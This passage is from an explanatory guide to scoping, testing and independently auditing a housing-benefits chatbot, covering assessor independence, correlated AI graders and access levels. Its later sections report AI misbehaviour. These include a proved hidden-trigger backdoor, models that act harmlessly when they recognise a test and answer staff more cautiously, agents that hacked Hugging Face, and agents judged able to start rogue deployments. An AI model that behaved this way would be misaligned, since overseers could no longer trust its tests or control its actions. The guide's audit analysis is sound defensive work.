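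| Measurands and limits | Materially wrong advice in at most 1% of in-scope conversations a month, in each language; advice instead of a handover in at most 5% of out-of-scope conversations; at most 5% of all conversations out of scope |
| Human oversight | Advisers return calls within one working day; a named official can switch the assistant off at any hour |
| Expiry | Twelve months after sign-off, or the day a new law changes who can claim, if sooner |
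| Changes allowed | New benefit rates in the rule index, if the assistant still passes a private set of 500 questions |
| Changes that void the scope | A new model version, tool, language or user group; a weaker filter; fewer advisers than the callback promise needs |

"Materially wrong" needs its own definition. The agency could count advice as materially wrong if a tenant who followed it would miss a deadline, fail to claim money they were due, or expect an amount more than 5% too high or too low. An incomplete answer would count if the missing part had one of those effects. Specialists would still disagree about some cases, but they would be arguing about consequences for the tenant, which are easier to check than whether an answer was good. Under this definition, the agency would judge each conversation as a whole. If an assistant gave a wrong answer and corrected it two messages later,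 the conversation would pass because the tenant would leave with the right advice.

The limit applies to each language separately because an average can hide a bad result for a small group. If a tenth of conversations are in Spanish and the rest are in English, and 5% of the Spanish conversations and 0.5% of the English ones contain materially wrong advice, the combined rate is 0.95%. The assistant would meet a 1% limit overall while giving Spanish speakers materially wrong advice ten times as often as English speakers.

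The entry on human oversight is specific for a similar reason. An assessor can book some calls and check whether advisers return them within a working day, but can't test the phrase "a human is in the loop", which many deployers would write instead.

The assessor draws its test conversations from inside the scope, but tenants haven't read the scope and may ask about matters outside it. If 4% of the 200,000 monthly conversations are about eviction, appeals or other excluded matters, the measured error rate doesn't cover those 8,000 conversations.

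The error rate for all conversations is 0.96 times the rate inside the scope plus 0.04 times the rate outside it. If the assessor finds a rate of 0.8% inside, the overall rate could be from about 0.8%, if the assistant handles all 8,000 outside conversations correctly, to about 4.8%, if it gets them all wrong. The overall rate stays within 1% only if fewer than about 5.8% of the outside conversations go wrong. The agency has some reason to expect a higher rate than that, since it excluded many of these subjects because they were difficult or because of the harm a mistake would do.

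This is why the scope has a separate limit for out-of-scope conversations in which the assistant gives advice instead of offering an adviser. Even at the 5% limit, 400 tenants a month would get advice that nobody had approved. People have to find these cases by reading a sample of all transcripts rather than relying on the assistant's labels, because the worst cases are likely to be those it did not label as out of scope.

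An agency could also improve its measured error rate by shrinking the scope. Suppose one conversation in ten concerns self-employed income, and the assistant gets 5% of those wrong and 0.6% of the rest. The overall error rate is 1.04%, so the assistant fails. If the agency excludes those conversations from the scope, the rate falls to 0.6% and the assistant passes, though its answers are no better and self-employed tenants will still ask it questions. The limit on the share of conversations outside the scope helps expose this tactic, because that share would rise by ten percentage points. An agency should publish the share beside the error rate.

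### When a changed system counts as new

If an agency approves Release 1.0 of an AI system in January and the supplier has a better model by March, someone has to decide whether the January results still hold.

Under the AI Act, an assessment no longer covers a system that has undergone a *substantial modification*. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) defines this as a change after release that the original assessment did not foresee or plan for, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. The modified system counts as a new one and needs a new assessment, even if the same deployer continues to use it (Article 43, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

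It can be hard to decide whether an ordinary change to a system calls for a reassessment. Schnurr imagines a retailer with software that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer might start using it for every job it advertises, or retrain it each year on the latest applications. It might change the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings page, which could change who gets an interview without altering any code or training data. Or the vendor might replace the underlying model. Schnurr thinks the answer often depends on what the first assessment anticipated. Whoever writes the scope therefore chooses between a wide one, which costs more to test at the start, and a narrow one, which leads to more reassessments later.

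He suggests sorting changes by whether they happen in the model, the rest of the system (tools, data sources and instructions), the safeguards, or the organisation around it. Organisational changes are the easiest to forget. If the benefits agency halves its team of advisers, the software doesn't change, but a tenant with an eviction notice may wait a week for the call that made the exclusion safe.

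A change to one system can also affect another. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to score patients' risk before surgery, and a second system uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. Under an agreed change plan, the maker of the scoring system recalibrates it on more recent patients, and it becomes more accurate for older people. But the alarm system's makers checked their system using the old scores, so it may now perform worse even though it hasn't changed. The benefits assistant depends on the agency's calculator in the same way, so the scope should list the calculator's version too.

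Small updates can add up. Suppose the assistant's rate starts at 0.7% and each of ten updates adds 0.05 percentage points. The rate ends at 1.2%, though no single increase looks alarming and most tests would be too small to detect one. The agency would miss this trend if it compared each release only with the previous one, so it should compare every release with the one it signed off. Schnurr raises the idea of checking periodically whether a run of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, but says regulators should weigh this against the burden on companies. He generally favours leaving routine updates alone. The series his paper belongs to had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others. They would bear some of that burden, but the argument that heavy rules discourage improvements is still reasonable.

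Assessors can reuse some earlier results when they reassess a system. Schnurr notes that, under the EU's general guide to product rules, manufacturers don't have to repeat tests on anything the modification doesn't affect. If the agency adds Polish, the assessor can keep the English and Spanish results, provided a quick check shows that the answers in those languages haven't changed.

Ferrario takes a philosophical approach, asking what makes an updated system the same system. His example is an AI triage system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak of respiratory disease, its maker retrains it overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation, while the hospital's engineers make their own changes. Accuracy stays stable and the maker insists that nothing essential has changed, but many clinicians think it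 is a different system. Under Ferrario's test, a system remains the same system if it keeps the same function, commitments (on accuracy, fairness, explanation and so on) and level of success in meeting them. The triage system probably fails this test because its commitments changed, even though its accuracy didn't.

Read literally, the test would also count a system as new whenever it improved. A usable scope needs a tolerance, such as allowing any error rate below 1%. But Ferrario is right to demand intended purposes that someone can test, and he identifies a gap that will matter to buyers. For stand-alone high-risk systems, the AI Act has no rule for deciding when two copies in use at the same time count as the same system. If a neighbouring country's agency buys the benefits assistant, it will want to reuse the test results. It should compare the scope with its own line by line and retest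 wherever they differ, which will include nearly all the entries on benefit rules.

### Deployment certificates and competence envelopes

Two recent proposals would make operating scopes more formal. In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) proposes that each deployment carry a digital certificate that regulators and insurers can check by computer. Saparning describes a deployment as *S* = (*M*, *D*, *A*, *H*, *C*, *U*): the model, its data, the actions open to it, the human oversight, the technical controls and the context of use. The deployment gets scores from 0 to 100 for risk, alignment with human goals and rules, effects on third parties, control and auditability. Each score must reach a threshold that the jurisdiction sets for that kind of use. Where safety is critical, the lower end of each score's uncertainty range must also reach it.

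Saparning defines risk as the expected probability and severity of harm, so a high risk score should be bad, but the rule approves deployments with high scores. The score for effects on third parties has the same problem. Saparning reports no trial, and it's unclear what a score of 70 for alignment would mean for a housing benefit chatbot. The certificate is a better idea than the scores. It would state the scope, any conditions, the expiry date and revocation status. An agency could adopt it and replace the five scores with its own measurands.

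Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, would find the edge of the scope by experiment. Their *competence envelope* is the set of operating conditions in which a model's predictions and the explanations of those predictions are both reliable enough:

*C* = { ω : *R*(ω) ≥ *r*₀ and *F*(ω) ≥ *f*₀ }

Here ω is a set of conditions, *R* is the reliability of the predictions, *F* is how faithfully the explanations reflect what the model computed, and *r*₀ and *f*₀ are the minimum acceptable values of *R* and *F*. The conditions vary in how far the data have drifted, how little training data there was, how much of the data someone has corrupted, and how short the system is of computing resources.

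In one experiment, researchers trained a simple classifier to predict which of 30,066 Telegram messages about war people would forward most. The classifier gave a set of possible answers that was supposed to include the right one 90% of the time. With 2,400 training messages, the sets included the right answer 93% of the time in January 2026 but 82% by May, as the news changed. The explanations for the predictions stayed fairly stable over those months, but became unstable when the researchers cut the training data to 300 messages, which barely affected the predictions. Checking only the predictions or only the explanations would therefore have missed one of these failures.

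The benefits agency could use the method for predictions to measure how the error rate rises as conversations get longer or the benefit rules get older, then set the scope's limits before the rate reaches 1%. That would be better than the 30-message limit in the table, which is a guess. The method for explanations would be harder to use because it needs access to the model's internals, which the agency's supplier may refuse. The experiments also used classifiers, including a small language model that the researchers had adapted for classification, and a classifier's answers are much easier to mark than free-text advice.

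Shakhovska and colleagues also prove a result that seems to contradict Konrad and colleagues. They construct two models that give identical predictions throughout testing, so no measure of those predictions can distinguish them. One has a hidden response to an input that never occurs in the tests, and its accuracy drops from 82% to 41% when that input appears after release. They conclude that ruling out this kind of failure requires looking inside the model.

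Konrad and colleagues accept that inspection may be the best way to find hidden objectives. They object only to letting it settle whether to deploy a system. The proof matters to anyone writing a scope because a conversation can meet every condition in the scope and still contain a phrase that no test included. Limits on tools and actions reduce the damage in that case, because an assistant that can't change a claim can only give bad advice.

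### Models that people use for everything

The main objection to defining an operating scope is that the most widely used AI products have no list of uses. People ask a general chatbot about tax, poetry and chest pain, and nobody could write, let alone test, a scope that named every subject.

Konrad and colleagues reply that a model trained for general use doesn't thereby have permission for every use. Each organisation that builds the model into a service is responsible for that service. This works well for the benefits agency, whose assistant does only one job, but less well for a company that gives all its staff a general assistant. Schnurr gives the example of a personnel department where people use such an assistant to summarise CVs, and some start using it to compare candidates. It's unclear when the company has turned an office tool into a high-risk hiring system.

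Under the European Commission's draft, a system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. This gives providers a reason to write real exclusions. But general assistants are useful because they are broad, and Schnurr worries that a low threshold would give many ordinary deployers the duties of a high-risk provider.

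The alternative is to define the scope by hazard and capability. The assessor lists the harms that matter wherever they occur, such as wrong doses of medicine or help with making a weapon, and sets a measurand and a limit for each. The AI Act makes roughly this division. According to the European Parliament's briefing, it regulates systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A hazard list covers only the harms its writers thought of, and a capability test measures what a model can do, which may be far from what it usually does. But a model's ability to help someone build a weapon is much the same in every product that doesn't block it, so it makes sense to test the model itself once. An assessor still has to measure wrong housing advice in the agency's own assistant.

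The uses of agents, systems that plan and act by themselves, are even harder to list. Schnurr points out that an agent with access to a company's systems could take on part of a hiring process without anyone having decided that it should, and he finds the AI Act's rule on changed purposes poorly suited to this. A company may not be able to predict everything a general agent will try to do, but it can list the agent's permissions, such as the files it may open, the people it may write to and the amount it may spend without approval. An assessor can then test whether the agent stays within those limits.

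## Choosing an independent assessor

Three organisations that call themselves independent offer to test the benefits assistant. A large consultancy has the most experience, but it earns twenty times as much from the assistant's supplier as the agency would pay it, and it helped the supplier design the answer filter. A start-up has no ties to the supplier but would mark the conversations with software that runs on the supplier's model. A university group employs two former housing advisers, but the supplier gives it free use of its models for research.

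The agency needs to know whether anyone with a stake in the result could influence the assessor. It also needs to know whether the assessor would overlook the same errors the assistant does, which can happen even if nobody tries to influence the assessment.

### Ownership, money and control

Evaluators have published some conditions of their own. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories. It concerns outside evaluators who work inside the leading AI companies, but most of it would suit any assessor. The signatories say that:

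- AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or pay it anything that depends on its findings.
- Companies should bring in several evaluators with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should keep full editorial control and publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Companies may ask only for time-limited redactions to protect such things as privacy and security.
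- Companies should not punish unflattering findings with lawsuits, and evaluators' funding should survive such findings.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors.

Ownership is the easiest of these to check, using the assessor's shareholder register and list of directors. The agency should also look for shared investors, since someone who owns part of both companies loses money if the assistant fails.

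A bidder's other business with the supplier is harder to judge because the letter doesn't define "significant". The agency could ask each bidder what share of its revenue came from the supplier in the last three years and set a limit, perhaps 5%. The consultancy is so large that it might stay under that limit, but it could still lose business worth twenty times its fee if it honestly reported a fail. So the agency should also compare the value of the supplier's business with the fee.

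The contract determines who has editorial control over the assessor's report. The supplier can reasonably read a draft and correct factual errors, provided the assessor keeps a record of what changed. A clause that requires the supplier's consent before publication gives the supplier a veto. The agency should also check who can end the contract early, and whether the assessor may then publish what it has found so far.

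The letter has no explicit condition about past help with the design. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune, Desai (2026) gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then issues a favourable report on them. The consultancy would be in that position if it assessed the answer filter. A different team might notice mistakes the designers missed, but the consultancy would still have to tell a client about failures in its own work.

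Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business if buyers demanded the qualifications she recommends. Several signatories of the letter run evaluation organisations and could gain too. But the letter's conditions would restrict whom those organisations can work for, which makes the conditions somewhat more credible than a plain call for more testing.

### The P, S and E grades

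Professional codes treat auditors as either independent or not. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose three grades instead: P (*principal*) for who controls the assessor, S (*substrate*) for the models, tools, filters and hosting that a system runs on, and E (*evidence*) for who could alter the evidence without anyone noticing.

| Grade | P: who controls the assessor | S: what it shares with the system under test | E: what the evidence consists of |
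|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model, instructions, filters, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Tools, filters or hosting, with a different model version | Logs that the provider controls and could rewrite |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party hires and pays | At most a cloud service; the model family, vendor and tools differ | Signed records with an outside witness, so later changes show |
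| 3 | An assessor that a third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI component, and a separate route to the data | Records from secure computing that also exposes fabrication at the source |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores, *g* = min(*P*, *S*, *E*). If a regulator appoints an assessor with full legal powers, *P* is 3, but the audit still gets 0 overall if the assessor uses the audited model to review that model's own account of what it did. If a developer won't disclose its technology, *S* can be at most 1, because nobody can tell what the developer and the assessor share. A named person must sign the opinion, whatever software helped to produce it.

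P depends on whose work the assessor is judging. An assessor hired by the benefits agency is independent of the supplier, but the agency wrote the assistant's instructions and maintains the index of benefit rules, and it may already have promised ministers a launch date. When the assessor judges the instructions or the index, the agency is paying for an audit of its own work, so P is 2. P would be 3 only if another body, such as a national audit office, appointed and paid the assessor.

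### Why a shared model adds little information

Suppose the supplier's model contains a mistaken rule that rent from a lodger doesn't count as income, and the assistant passes this on to tenants. The start-up's grading software runs on the same model, so it will probably mark the advice as correct.

Ghanem and Al-Bander express this with a standard formula. If the system and the assessor each miss a fault with probability *p*, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then:

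Pr(both miss) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

If the system and the assessor each miss 10% of faults (*p* = 10%) and their misses are unrelated (ρ = 0), 1% of faults are missed by both. If they always miss the same faults (ρ = 1), 10% are missed by both, the same as without an assessor.

Adding more copies of the grader doesn't solve the problem. The number of independent opinions that *n* graders provide is:

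*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.5, ten graders are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can never bring the total above two. Using graders from different vendors helps less than one might expect. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.44. Some questions are hard for everyone. In an older experiment they also cite, 27 versions of a program, written independently to one specification, failed together far more often than they would have by chance.

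They then assume a degree of overlap for each S grade and calculate that an assessor would catch 9.9% of the faults the system missed at S = 0, 50.9% at S = 2 and 85.9% at S = 3. If the benefits assistant gave materially wrong advice in 3% of conversations, three times its limit, a grader with those catch rates and no false alarms would flag about 0.3%, 1.5% or 2.6% of conversations. The assistant would pass easily with the start-up's software and fail with either of the others.

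These three figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the overlap for graders of housing advice. The S = 2 figure comes from the nine judges' marking of generated text, which was not an audit, and the other two depend on values that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

In the same model, an outside firm can do worse than an in-house team. In the worst case, an outside firm that uses the audited system's model family finds and reports 8.9% of missed faults. An in-house team with different technology and secure records finds and reports 51.6%, even though Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that it reports only 60% of what it finds, against 90% for the outside firm. On their figures, the in-house team would have to suppress about nine in ten of its findings before the outside firm did better. Even under a less generous assumption about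 its technology, the in-house team finds and reports 30.6%.

That comparison also shows a weakness in using the lowest grade as the overall grade. The in-house audit gets an overall grade of 1 because of P, but in the model it outperforms an audit graded 2 on all three, which catches 45.8% in the worst case. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge this and want auditors to publish all three grades, and buyers should read them all.

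A person who checks an answer without AI counts as S = 3 for that check, so the university group's former advisers are valuable. But people can also use the same non-AI tools as the system. If the advisers look up the right amount in the agency's own benefit calculator, which the assistant also uses, any error in the calculator will make wrong advice look right. They should work out at least a sample of amounts directly from the regulations.

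### Who selects and who pays

Most outside audits of algorithms use the simplest scheme, in which the developer chooses and pays the auditor. It needs no new institution and can start quickly, but an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

Some of the best evidence that it matters how an assessor is chosen comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to hire their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that randomly moved about half of the factories studied to a new scheme. The researchers assigned auditors to these factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the readings. Auditors under the old scheme often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above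 it. Those under the new scheme reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less. Because the researchers changed selection, payment and checking together, a regulator who copied only one of these changes might get a weaker result.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a similar system for AI, in which a federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, fund them from industry fees and assign them to audits. Companies would choose whether to pay the fees, so those with the most to hide could presumably stay out. The proposal keeps testing in private hands partly on the grounds that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. But the clearinghouse would also be federal, so political pressure could affect which auditors it accredits.

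A public body can also run the tests itself. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to its parent agency, NIST. The Federation's claim that AI safety rests "entirely" on company tests and company-selected vendors is therefore too strong. However, CAISI works through agreements with developers, and these are weaker than a legal right of access.

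The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed framework that would make CAISI's testing mandatory before release. It points out that there are only about five leading developers, so having the government assess them could be faster than building a new private assessment industry, and more independent. But under that framework CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed the deadline. If CAISI were understaffed, the testing requirement would do little more than delay releases.

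Under a fourth scheme, the state licenses private bodies and developers hire from the approved list. The state needs fewer testers of its own, but it has to check the licensed bodies' work, or developers will gradually switch to the most lenient one.

| Scheme | Who selects | Who pays | Likely P grade | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hires | Developer | Developer | 2 | The assessor wants repeat business |
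| Clearinghouse assigns | Clearinghouse | Industry, through a common fund | 3 if access is enforceable | Companies may not join |
| Public body tests | Government | Taxpayers or industry fees | 3 if access is enforceable | Too few staff, or political pressure |
| Licensed private bodies | Usually the developer, from a list | Usually the developer | 2 | Assessors may compete on leniency |

Having a public body test the benefits assistant creates an extra problem, because the same government would be responsible for both the assistant and the test. A body that reports to parliament would be a better choice than one that answers to the minister in charge of benefits.

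### How nine other industries divide the work

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, mostly in the United States. The regimes cover aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power networks and government contractors. For each regime, the paper examines who designs the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

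Public bodies were more involved where outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks were poorly understood, claims were expensive to verify, the information was sensitive or the industry had a few large firms. In aviation, public bodies play a large part in all three steps. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors.

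Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into a procedure. A government first uses those four conditions to judge how critical an audit is. If it's highly critical, a public body should do the audit or appoint an auditor. If not, efficiency matters more, and the government asks who already has the staff, skills and access, or could build them. It then assigns each step of the audit to whoever fits best.

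For advanced AI, the researchers recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical model tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private firms, under public oversight, could audit governance and security and run tests that only involve sending a model questions and reading its answers. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff, though the researchers call their estimates rough.

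The study describes who does what but doesn't measure whether any regime works. An industry's arrangements may reflect lobbying or history as much as good design. Even aviation is a mixed example, since the US regulator lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, a practice that drew heavy criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

Still, the procedure gives a sensible result for the benefits assistant. Bad advice could lead to a tenant losing their home, but the benefit rules are public and specialists can check answers cheaply without seeing inside the model. A private assessor under public oversight should be enough. Far more organisations also deploy chatbots than build leading models, so a public body that could test five developers couldn't test every deployer.

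### What current rules require

Illinois will require large developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law, SB 315, was the first of its kind in any US state when the governor signed it in July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). It doesn't help a buyer choosing an assessor today, and its value will depend partly on who qualifies as an auditor. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that an earlier law, New York City's on hiring software, defines an independent auditor narrowly. A British toolkit for public-sector AI, from September 2026, suggests testers who are "independent from the AI project team" without saying how independent.

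The usual way to check an assessor's competence is *accreditation*, in which a recognised body examines the assessor against a published standard. ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, is the standard for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. It has rules on impartiality, but Ghanem and Al-Bander found nothing in it about shared technology or whether anyone could alter the evidence.

This accreditation is for checking management systems, so ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing and calibration laboratories, is closer to what the agency needs. With either accreditation, the agency should read the scope, which lists the work it covers. It should also ask how often the assessor's software misses errors and how often it flags correct answers. It needs both rates because software could avoid missing any errors by flagging every answer. Even established auditors may not know these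 rates. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a British review that found that the six largest audit firms did not formally monitor how automated tools affected audit quality.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, is broader but voluntary. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which later White House statements list as SpaceX. The two-page text is in the American Presidency Project's online archive, and also goes by the name "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises it, each company should have four layers of control:

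1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Desai mainly criticizes the accord for not defining who may do the outside assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could apparently meet the third layer by hiring a firm that helped design its controls, uses its models and relies on its logs, even though the overall grade would be 0.

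Desai's commercial interest doesn't make her wrong about this. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) is friendlier to the accord. Londono considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but also thinks it leaves questions about governing advanced AI unanswered.

On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The auditor's job has also become less clear. The accord calls for someone to assess the company's controls, while the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* refers to an auditor who will "monitor model safety". A firm could do either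 job without doing the other. The companies could remove some of the doubt by publishing each auditor's contract, its other business with the company, and its P, S and E grades.

### Evaluators' ties to movements

Some critics worry more about evaluators' beliefs than about who their clients are. Several well-known AI evaluation groups have founders, staff or donors with links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and counts preventing AI catastrophe among its priorities. The critics say these groups look hardest for the dangers they already believe in, and that alarming results help them raise money and win support for the laws they favour.

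One reply is that beliefs are easier to guard against than payments, because when an evaluator publishes its methods, people with other beliefs can repeat the test. Repeating a test is a good way to check its result but a weaker way to check the choice of test. An evaluator that cares mainly about biological weapons may never measure bad housing advice, which leaves others no test to repeat. The AI Evaluator Forum's answer is to use several evaluators with different viewpoints and let them publish their disagreements.

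The letter's conditions also have support from more than one movement. Geoffrey Hinton, who warns that AI could wipe out humanity, signed the letter alongside Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical of such forecasts, and Joy Buolamwini, who is best known for exposing bias in face recognition. But developers could still choose all their evaluators from the same small circle.

Shared beliefs can come with financial ties, which the agency can check. Jaan Tallinn, a prominent funder of AI safety work, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. If an assessor depends on a donor who also owns part of a developer, the agency should treat that as an ownership tie, whatever the donor believes.

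For the benefits assistant, an assessor's beliefs about AI matter less because the operating scope already specifies what to measure. Dislike of AI or enthusiasm for it could still make an assessor harsh or generous, respectively, in borderline cases. The agency can have specialists who don't work for the assessor mark some of those cases without seeing the assessor's verdicts.

### Facts that should rule out an assessor

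The consultancy should not get the contract, because it worked on the filter and receives income from the supplier. The start-up could qualify if it replaced its grading software or had people mark the answers. The university group could qualify if it gave up the supplier's free access to the assistant for the length of the contract and the agency paid for access instead. Neither has everything the agency needs, so a joint bid might be best, with the start-up running the conversations and the former advisers marking them.

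The agency can put the following list in its invitation to bid and reject any assessor to which one of these applies:

- The supplier, or a major investor in it, owns part of the assessor or has a seat on its board.
- The supplier provides more than 5% of the assessor's revenue, or pays it more in a year than the test is worth.
- Any payment or future contract depends on the result.
- The supplier chose the assessor, or can dismiss it.
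- The supplier can rewrite the findings or block their publication.
- The assessor, or anyone on its test team, helped build the assistant or its safety controls.
- The assessor's grading software uses the supplier's model family, and no person or fixed rule checks the verdicts that decide the result.
- The assessor won't disclose its clients, its funders or the AI models it uses.
- Nobody on the test team knows the housing benefit rules well enough to mark an answer without the agency's calculator.
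- No named person will sign the report and accept responsibility for it.

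## Agreeing what the assessor can see and do

The agency hires the start-up and the university group together, and the supplier offers them the same chat window that tenants will use. The assessor can use it to find out how often the assistant gives test tenants materially wrong advice. The agency also wants to know whether the answer filter is hiding a weak model and whether the supplier has had similar complaints from other customers, but the assessor can't find out either from the chat window.

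The parties should list the claims the agency wants checked, then work out what access each one requires. They need to do this before testing starts, because a supplier has little reason to grant more access after a bad result.

### Five levels of access

The chat window is a *public interface*. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) calls this black-box access, meaning that the assessor sends inputs and reads outputs. This access supports claims about how often the product fails on ordinary requests, how well it works for unfamiliar kinds of user and how easily people can trick it. The paper criticises black-box testing as mostly asking a machine whether it is safe. That criticism is unfair to the benefits test, because housing advisers compare the answers with the regulations, but it is fairer to tests for a danger that a model might conceal.

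Black-box testing can't rule out rare failures. If the assistant tells one tenant in 50,000 to stop paying rent, 6,000 test conversations have only about an 11% chance of including a case, though real use would produce about four a month. Models may also treat testers differently. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the non-profit lab Transluce found that models gave more cautious answers to people they took for AI company staff. The effects were small on average, but the assessor should still have accounts that look like any tenant's.

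An *interface without filters* lets an assessor see how much a good result depends on the safeguards. If the model gives materially wrong advice in 4% of conversations and the filter stops 80% of those, tenants get wrong advice in 0.8%. If a new kind of question lowers the filter's catch rate to 70%, the figure rises to 1.2% and the assistant fails. An assessor who saw only the 0.8% wouldn't know how small a drop in the catch rate would cause that failure. The unfiltered figure alone doesn't measure how often tenants will receive wrong advice.

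*Internal records and staff* support claims about what has already gone wrong and whether people follow their own procedures. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. He exaggerates, since an auditor can learn a lot from a well-kept complaints log. But only the supplier's staff can explain why they closed 30 complaints about lodgers' rent as "user error", and records can't show failures that nobody noticed.

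METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed two sections of one Anthropic risk report and had much more access for one than for the other. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also shared extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold. Because the reviews covered different sections, they don't show how much difference the extra data made. Still, a reviewer who has only the report can judge its reasoning but has little way to tell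 what the company left out.

*Model internals* are the numbers inside the model, both the fixed weights and the activations that change with each input. Tlaie and Farrell distinguish grey-box access, which shows some of these, from white-box access, which shows everything. Under an arrangement they call de facto white-box, the assessor can run any analysis on the model but can't copy the weights. With some access to internals, an assessor can look for:

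- signs in the activations that the model is making up an answer;
- a hidden trigger phrase that changes its behaviour;
- personal attributes, such as sex or ethnicity, that carry too much weight in a decision;
- safeguards that weaken after further training.

Access to a model's internals matters most when the model might behave well only because it recognises a test. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates advanced models, warns that a deceptive model with this ability could appear harmless to assessors and act differently after release. Inspecting the internals gives the assessor evidence beyond the model's answers, but it doesn't give an error rate. Tlaie and Farrell hope that inspection will reveal harmful abilities however people deploy a model, but they acknowledge that the same model can behave very differently across applications. The clinical study that Konrad and colleagues cite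 is also a reason for caution, because a model's answers often failed to reflect hazards detectable inside the model.

*Intermediate versions* are the ones a developer trains and often uses internally before release. They support claims about when a problem began and whether the developer's checks caught it. The main example in Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) is an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo Research stands to gain from this argument because it has been preparing to do this kind of work inside companies, but the point about timing is hard to dispute. However, results from an early version don't carry over to the released one, because later training can remove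 or add faults.

Some of the most serious claims concern AI that the public never uses, so tests of released products cannot support them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information than evaluators had in earlier work. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments (copies running outside the company's control), but could not have made them very robust.

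The assessor of the benefits assistant needs much less access. They should ask for tenant accounts, an unfiltered copy of the assistant, the complaints and incident records, and interviews with the engineers who maintain the filter. Access to the weights would add cost and security problems without helping much to measure wrong housing advice.

### AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit report need to know how much the auditor accepted without checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers, meaning those whose systems are no more than a year behind the best.

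| Level | What the audit requires | What readers can rely on | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public access, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Conclusions mainly about a particular system | The best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Conclusions that also cover risks across the company | A near-term goal |
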